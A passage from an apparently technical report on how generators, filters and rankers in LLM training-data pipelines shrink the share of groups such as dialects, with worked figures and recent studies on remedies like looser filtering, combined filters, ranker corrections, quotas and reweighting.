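Grafberger notes that mlinspect is limited because it checks operations one at a time. Small biases at every stage, as in the earlier chain of five, could pass these checks and still add up to a large loss. The library also only works on code written with popular data-science libraries whose operations it can recognize. It was designed for tables of records about people, and a team would have to supply its own labels for properties of generated text, such as dialect or tone. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (2025) describes a newer system that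 also tracks individual records and can infer the history of single values within them.

When a bias is new, a team can restore the previous version of each stage, one at a time, and see whether the group's share recovers. If it never does, the incoming data may have changed instead. Budhathoki and colleagues designed their method for such comparisons between an old and a new version of a system. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a map for organizing the search. An analyst first finds the responsible subsystem, then the component within it, and finally checks whether an outside change explains the shift. Leest and colleagues have not yet evaluated the approach.

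### Items the generator never wrote

Records of past runs contain the candidates that the generator produced, so a team can work out what a different ranker would have chosen from them. However, the records do not include the candidates that a different generator would have produced, and better tracking cannot supply them.

In *CASP*, Chapagain (2026) studies this problem in recommender systems, where a generator proposes items and a ranker picks one. A company wants to use its old logs to decide which new generator-ranker pair to try. For each possible choice, let μ be the probability that the old system made it and π the probability that the new one would. Chapagain defines the *support burden* as the average of (π/μ)² over the old system's choices. The larger it is, the more an estimate from the old logs depends on a few rare cases.

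Suppose the old system chose an answer with an analogy for 1% of prompts, and the new one would for 50%. The burden is then about 25, so an estimate from 10,000 logged choices could be as noisy as one from 400 fresh choices. If the old system never chose an analogy, μ is zero and the logs contain no information about how well analogies work.

Chapagain's method, CASP, subtracts a penalty for this burden from each pair's estimated value. A test used film ratings from the MovieLens website and four artificial generators, which proposed popular films, films in the user's favorite genres, films that similar users liked, or obscure films. Choosing pairs by estimated value alone gave an average estimate of 0.888, but the old system could never have made about 65% of the recommendations from those pairs, so the estimates for those recommendations came only from a prediction model. CASP chose pairs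 with a lower estimate, 0.831, and almost no such recommendations.

This does not show that CASP's choices were better, because the old system was a reconstruction and there were no real outcomes to check against. In the harder simulations, where the true values were known, a rival method did slightly better than CASP on average (0.722 against 0.715) but relied more on poorly covered choices. CASP mainly warns a team when its logs cannot support a conclusion.

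This limits what a team can conclude when something is missing from a data pipeline's output. If a dataset contains no humorous explanations and the generator never wrote any, the filter and ranker had none to reject. Accounting would assign the whole loss to the generator, and the team might replace it and then find that the ranker discards every humorous explanation the new one writes. To check for this in advance, the team can add humorous explanations from people or another model to the candidates, much as the Gaperon team hid test questions among web pages to see how classifiers ranked them.

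## How to reduce the bias and what each remedy costs

The right remedy depends on where in the pipeline the text is lost. Loosening the filter cannot recover a kind of answer that the generator never writes. If the ranker discards that kind of answer, generating more of it can compensate, but this is inefficient. Quotas and reweighting correct the mix of outputs without changing the models, which makes them useful when several stages contribute to the bias.

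### Mixing and guiding generators

A team with a narrow generator can add other generators or give the existing one a list of aspects to cover. In the YouTube study, giving one model aspects to cover added more variety than using several models. This guidance needs little extra computation, but someone has to supply the list, and the data will lack whatever it leaves out. Adding generators means running more models and finding out which can be trusted on which prompts.

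Mixing also makes it less likely that one model's habits will be mistaken for quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a form of preference tuning that trains a model on pairs of answers, one labeled "chosen" and one "rejected". Usually several models write the answers and an LLM judge picks the better one. A cheaper method uses two models from the same family and always labels the larger model's answer as chosen.

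With that recipe, any difference in style between the two models predicts the label. If a feature appears in a share p₁ of the larger model's answers and p₂ of the smaller model's, someone who looked only at that feature could pick out the chosen answer with an accuracy of

1/2 + |p₁ − p₂|/2

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which answer in a pair came from the larger model by bullet points alone, with ties broken at random, is 75% accurate. Collecting more pairs doesn't narrow the gap. Even when the overall gap is zero, the models can differ within subjects. For example, the larger model might use more bold text in mathematics and less in programming, and a model in training can learn both rules.

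The chosen answer was the longer one in 82% of pairs from two Qwen3 models, compared with 55% of pairs in a dataset that used many generators and a judge. The table shows the average percentage-point change in seven test scores after training on each of three kinds of pairs.

| Model trained | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine generators, no judge | Many generators and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
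| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Using more varied generators raised the average score for three of the four models, but much of the gain came from one test of following precise instructions. On the other six tests, the nine-generator data did better than data from single pairs for two models and worse for the other two. Most of the nine generators were also absent from the single pairs. A smaller pool of models already used in the pairs improved scores by only 0.2 to 0.4 points for three models and not at all for the fourth.

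Variety therefore seems to help a little, and the judged data was better in every case. Mixing model families also makes the recipe more work, because size doesn't predict quality across families and so can't be used to rank the models. Gemma 2 2B, for example, scored well above Qwen1.5 4B before any of this training. Curci and colleagues had to sort their nine generators into three tiers by benchmark scores.

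### Filtering less

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the most extreme remedy for a filter that discards too much, which is to remove it. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters. On the smallest sample, they compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which looked for common English words, kept 50% of the tokens, and the full DCLM pipeline kept 2%. They trained on each dataset for as many passes as were useful, then measured loss on three other text collections.

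The unfiltered text was the worst of the six datasets when training used the least computation, but it became the best for models of 330 million parameters or more trained for enough passes. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on unfiltered text than on four of the five filtered versions.

The training needed to beat the best result from RefinedWeb's filters grew faster than the sample. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three through the 2-billion-token sample and ten through the 10-billion-token sample. An 80-million-parameter model beat the filters on the smallest sample but not on the largest. For a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that beating them would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs.

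DCLM's pipeline leaves about 14 million tokens of the smallest sample, so a large model soon has to repeat them. The experiment therefore largely compares poor text that is new with good text that the model has already been trained on many times. Even very poor new text can be more useful than repeated good text. Adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words still appeared together.

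Filtering still helps when computation is limited. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through DCLM's dataset with one pass through the collection it came from, which is ten times larger. With the same number of training tokens, the filtered data produced better models at sizes up to 12.6 billion parameters. The result depended on stronger weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small and discourages memorization. With the usual setting, ten passes gave an average score of 0.489 across 22 tasks, and doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523.

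The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. The larger collection in Fang and colleagues' test had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so they never tested raw web text. Fang and colleagues also expect heavy repetition to work less well than looser filtering once data is much scarcer than computation, which is the situation Mohri and colleagues set up.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, measured how the best filtering cut-off changes during training. They mixed ordinary web text with text that DCLM's classifier had scored highly, and varied the cut-off. Early in training, the top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss. After about 5 billion tokens the top 10% did better, and by 30 billion its loss was 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. A cut-off chosen in short trial runs is therefore likely to be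 too strict for the final run.

None of these experiments measured effects on dialects or other groups. Dropping a filter returns a group to its share of the raw data, which may be far below the target, and later stages can still remove the group. In the worked example, removing the filter would raise the group's share from 5.2% to 7.6% if the ranker's pass rates stayed the same, still far below the 20% target.

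Unfiltered data also contains false statements. Mohri and colleagues had a model check web documents related to four subjects in MMLU, and those supporting the right answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one. This is somewhat reassuring for exam subjects, but it is little evidence about harmful text or topics where false claims are common. In their theory, a filter helps with a question if it keeps a larger share of the documents with the right answer than of those with a wrong one. A very strict filter can fail to do this on a rare subject by discarding nearly every document with the right answer.

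### Combining filters

A *union* keeps a document if any filter accepts it, an *intersection* keeps it only if all filters do, and *averaging* keeps it if the mean of the filters' scores passes a cut-off. All three can balance out the faults of individual filters only if those faults differ.

Suppose two filters each pass 30% of a group and 45% of everything else, like the filter in the worked example. Suppose also that their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and are unrelated to each other within each group. The last column shows the result if the team then adjusts the cut-offs so that 45% of everything else still passes.

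| Rule | Share of the group / of the rest passing, same cut-offs | Effect on the group's odds, same cut-offs | Effect on the group's odds, same volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 30% / 45% | × 0.67 | × 0.67 |
| Union | 51% / 70% | × 0.73 | × 0.61 |
| Intersection | 9% / 20% | × 0.44 | × 0.59 |
| Average | 23% / 43% | × 0.53 | × 0.55 |

Taking the union of the two filters' selections reduces the bias only because it keeps more data. When the amount of data kept is the same, every combination is more biased than one filter alone. Averaging the scores is the most biased, because it cancels the random part of the scores and keeps the bias that both filters share. If the second filter instead favored the group as much as the first penalized it, averaging would remove the bias completely.

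*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) selects documents that appear in several public datasets. It treats this overlap as a sign of quality, on the grounds that pipelines with different errors are unlikely to keep the same bad page. But if all the pipelines mark down informal writing, keeping only the documents they share removes more of it than any one pipeline would.

Simple rules for combining quality scores can also select less useful data. *Meta-rater* (2025) reports that models trained on data selected by averaging 25 quality scores had an average test score of 44.65, compared with 47.01 when the weights were learned. With another set of scores, intersection reached 45.17 and learned weights 46.35. *Meta-rater* attributes intersection's lower result to the fact that one low score can exclude a document that other raters scored highly. However, learned weights tie the selection more closely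 to the results the team used to choose them.

A team can also mix the filters' outputs in fixed proportions. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) did this with FineWeb-Edu and DCLM's dataset while building SmolLM2, a small open model. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on each dataset and on two mixtures of them, using 350 billion tokens for each model. The table gives four of their six test scores and the average of all six.

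| Training data | MMLU | ARC | HellaSwag | CommonsenseQA | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 37.5 | 57.5 | 60.1 | 36.2 | 51.6 |
| DCLM | 35.5 | 53.5 | 62.3 | 40.1 | 51.5 |
| 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 37.0 | 56.0 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 52.0 |
| 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM | 36.5 | 53.2 | 61.4 | 39.9 | 51.0 |

The team chose the 60/40 mix, which scored close to the better of the two datasets on most tests. But its average score is less than half a point above that of either dataset alone, and the 40/60 mix scored below both. With differences this small and irregular, chance could explain the advantage. The gain in quantity is more certain, since the two datasets together hold 5.1 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion in FineWeb-Edu alone. A group's share of the mixture is the weighted average of its shares in the two datasets, so a group that both filters discard is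 still missing from the mixture.

Rules can also combine "and" with "or". *GneissWeb* (2025), from IBM, describes a filter that keeps a page if at least one of two classifiers accepts it and at least one of two simple checks finds nothing unusual. One check measures readability, and the other measures the number of tokens per character. The rule kept about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens and raised the average score of 1.4-billion-parameter models from 56.3 to 58.4. Models trained on DCLM's stricter selection scored 61.4 in the same comparison, but that selection contains only 3.8 trillion tokens.

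### Correcting the ranker

Subtracting points for length can correct a ranker that rewards long answers, but it can also make the model trained with it less accurate and more confident. Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a Skywork reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shortened from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, did not change, so a team that relied on multiple-choice tests would have missed the drop in accuracy.

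Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that expressing doubt takes words. Suppose a careful, correct answer scores 5.0 and has 100 tokens, while a blunt, wrong one scores 4.5 and has 80. After a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, the scores are 1.0 and 1.3, so the wrong answer ranks higher. Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. Reducing one bias doesn't weaken the optimization, which shifts to other features that the reward model happens to score highly.

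The team also applied two published corrections to five reward models and used them for best-of-n selection. One correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when different prompts were pooled. But on a set of general requests, the four newer reward models all ended up favoring short answers among those to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points in one case.

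Testing a corrected ranker on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such failures. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction, with the same results on the fixed set, can succeed with one generator and do harm with another, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. They recommend running the corrected ranker on fresh candidates from at least two generators, then measuring the accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy of the answers it selects. Even the full test covers only these features. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough of this evidence to establish that it worked.

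Using several rankers doesn't require changing any of them, but each candidate must be scored several times. Averaging the scores cancels preferences that differ between rankers and keeps those they share, such as a tendency to score expressions of doubt lower. Switching between rankers at random can preserve more variety than averaging, but in the image experiments, alternating between two rewards reliably protected both groups only when the split was nearly even.

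### Quotas and separate cut-offs

A quota sets a group's share first and uses the score only to choose within the group.

1. Label every item by group, such as topic, dialect or difficulty.
2. Multiply the size of the dataset by the group's target share to get its number of places.
3. Rank the group's items against each other and fill the places from the top.

Under a quota, each group's cut-off is the lowest score admitted from that group, so cut-offs differ between groups. Suppose 30% of one group's texts pass the filter, compared with 45% of all other texts. Under the normal assumption used above, the group's average score is 0.4 standard deviations lower, so its cut-off must be lower by the same amount to equalize the pass rates. The quota lowers the dataset's accuracy if the group's texts are less accurate, but if the filter just gives lower scores to dialect spelling, the admitted texts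 are as good as the others.

Separate cut-offs without target shares can distort the mix further. Ben Allal and colleagues trained one educational classifier per programming language. They used a cut-off of 3 for nearly all languages but 2 for Java, because Java did better on tests with the lower cut-off.

| Language | Tokens before (billions) | Tokens after (billions) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
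| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 92% |
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 43% |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 25% |
| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 23% |

Test scores improved in all four languages, but Java's share of this code rose from 22% to 46%. A team that wants the original balance would have to restore it when sampling from the filtered pool.

Exempting broad subjects from strict filtering works like an informal quota. The GneissWeb team used gentler cut-offs for science, education, technology and medicine, where good pages are often hard to read. Extending this to news, politics and finance lowered scores, so they kept it to those four subjects. In CuraWeb, Li and colleagues exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the hand-written rules. Measured over 26 topics, CuraWeb is as diverse as a dataset split evenly among 19.6 topics, compared with 13.3 for FineWeb-Edu and 21.7 for the raw crawl. Models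 with 3 billion parameters averaged 48.1% after training on CuraWeb, 46.3% on DCLM's data and 44.3% on FineWeb-Edu. DCLM's topics are just as diverse as CuraWeb's, so topic diversity doesn't explain CuraWeb's lead over it.

Quotas depend on the labels and on having enough items to choose from. Crossing WebOrganizer's 24 topics with its 24 formats gives 576 groups, and some will contain too few good pages to meet their quotas. The shortage can be severe for difficult problems, which is why DART-Math had to generate so many extra solutions. A quota also can't preserve variation that nobody labeled. If the target is 20% dialect text, the ranker can still fill that 20% with the dialect texts closest to standard English.

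### Reweighting by inverse pass rate

Reweighting keeps the selected items and changes how often each one appears in training. Each item's weight is 1 divided by its group's pass rate, so that it also represents the similar items that the pipeline removed.

In the worked example, 4.5% of the group's items survive both stages (30% × 15%), compared with 11.25% of the others (45% × 25%). The inverses of these pass rates give weights of 22.2 and 8.9. Only their ratio matters, so each surviving item from the group should appear 2.5 times as often as each of the other survivors. The group's 540 survivors then count as 1,350 against 9,900, or 12% of the total. This matches the group's share of the generator's output, because the weights correct only for the two stages after it. Reaching the 20% target would take a ratio of 4.6.

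Reweighting a group's surviving items works if they resemble the items the filter rejected. If the filter passed only formal text in a dialect, reweighting increases the share of that formal text but doesn't restore the dialect's informal text.

Weighting is useless when the pass rate is near zero and impossible when nothing survives. Suppose 6 of a group's 12,000 texts survive, a pass rate of 0.05%. Each survivor gets a weight of 2,000, so it would appear 225 times as often as any other text, and the model would probably memorize it. Chance alone could easily have left four survivors or eight, which would have made the weight 3,000 or 1,500.

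How much repetition a model tolerates depends on what surrounds the repeated text. Sedova and colleagues calculate the number of passes as

r = h × D / U

where h is the group's share of training, D is the total number of training tokens and U is the group's number of unique tokens. A group with 1 billion unique tokens that makes up 10% of a 200-billion-token run goes through 20 passes. In more than 2,000 training runs, scarce text mixed with plentiful fresh text tolerated up to 15 to 20 passes before results got worse. The usual rule of thumb, about four passes, comes from runs that repeated everything.

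Those models had at most 805 million parameters, and the larger ones began to overfit sooner. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) also warns that the best number of passes for a small model may not be the best for a larger one. It is unclear what else affects the best number. Sedova and colleagues found that it depends on how much unique text there is, while *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that it hardly depends on the amount of unique text but is strongly linked to how well the model can predict that kind of text.

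Repetition can also vary by document. Fang and colleagues gave high-scoring documents up to five copies and lower-scoring ones fewer. When data was scarce, this scored slightly better than repeating all the selected documents equally (41.2 against 40.4). They warn that resampling can amplify biases, since any group that the classifier favors gets more copies.

A team can prevent near-zero pass rates by replacing the hard cut-off with sampling. *InfoLaw* (2026) averages the scores of two quality classifiers, sorts documents into bands and draws more heavily from the higher bands. If even the lowest band has a small, known chance of selection, every kind of text keeps a usable weight. A team can also let a random 5% of the group bypass both stages, which guarantees a pass rate of at least 5% and so a weight of at most 20. The drawback is that the stages would have correctly rejected some of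 those items.

### A quota or a new ranker

In the worked example, the group should make up 20% of the data but ends up at 5.2%. The filter leaves 3,600 of the group's items and 39,600 others, and the ranker selects 10,440 items from the two combined. The team can impose a quota at the ranking stage, replace the ranker, or generate more of the group's text.

| Choice | Final share | What it takes |
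|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.2% | – |
| A ranker that treats both groups equally | 8.3% | A new ranker, tested for new biases |
| A 20% quota with the current ranker | 20% | Accepting 58% of the group's filtered items instead of 15% |
| The current ranker and more generation | 20% | 43,000 more of the group's items |
| The equal ranker and more generation | 20% | 21,000 more of the group's items |

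Replacing the ranker alone can't reach the target, because the group's share has already fallen to 8.3% before the ranking step. A quota reaches 20% at once, but the team has to accept items from the group that are much further down the ranking. With normally distributed scores, the average accepted item from the group would drop from 1.55 standard deviations above the group's mean to 0.67. If the ranker picks one answer per prompt, the team would fill the quota from prompts where the group's best answer lost by the smallest margin.

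The choice of remedy depends on why the ranker scores the group lower, which the team can test with pairs of answers that differ only in dialect. If the ranker scores answers lower for the dialect itself, a quota alone would still select the answers with the least dialect, so the team has to change the ranker first. Generating another 21,000 items would then meet the target without lowering the standard. If the pairs score equally and people agree that the group's answers are worse, a new ranker would not help, and the team should look for a generator that writes better answers for the group. In the meantime, a 12% quota would restore the group's share to what it was in the generator's output, by accepting 35% of the group's items that passed the filter.
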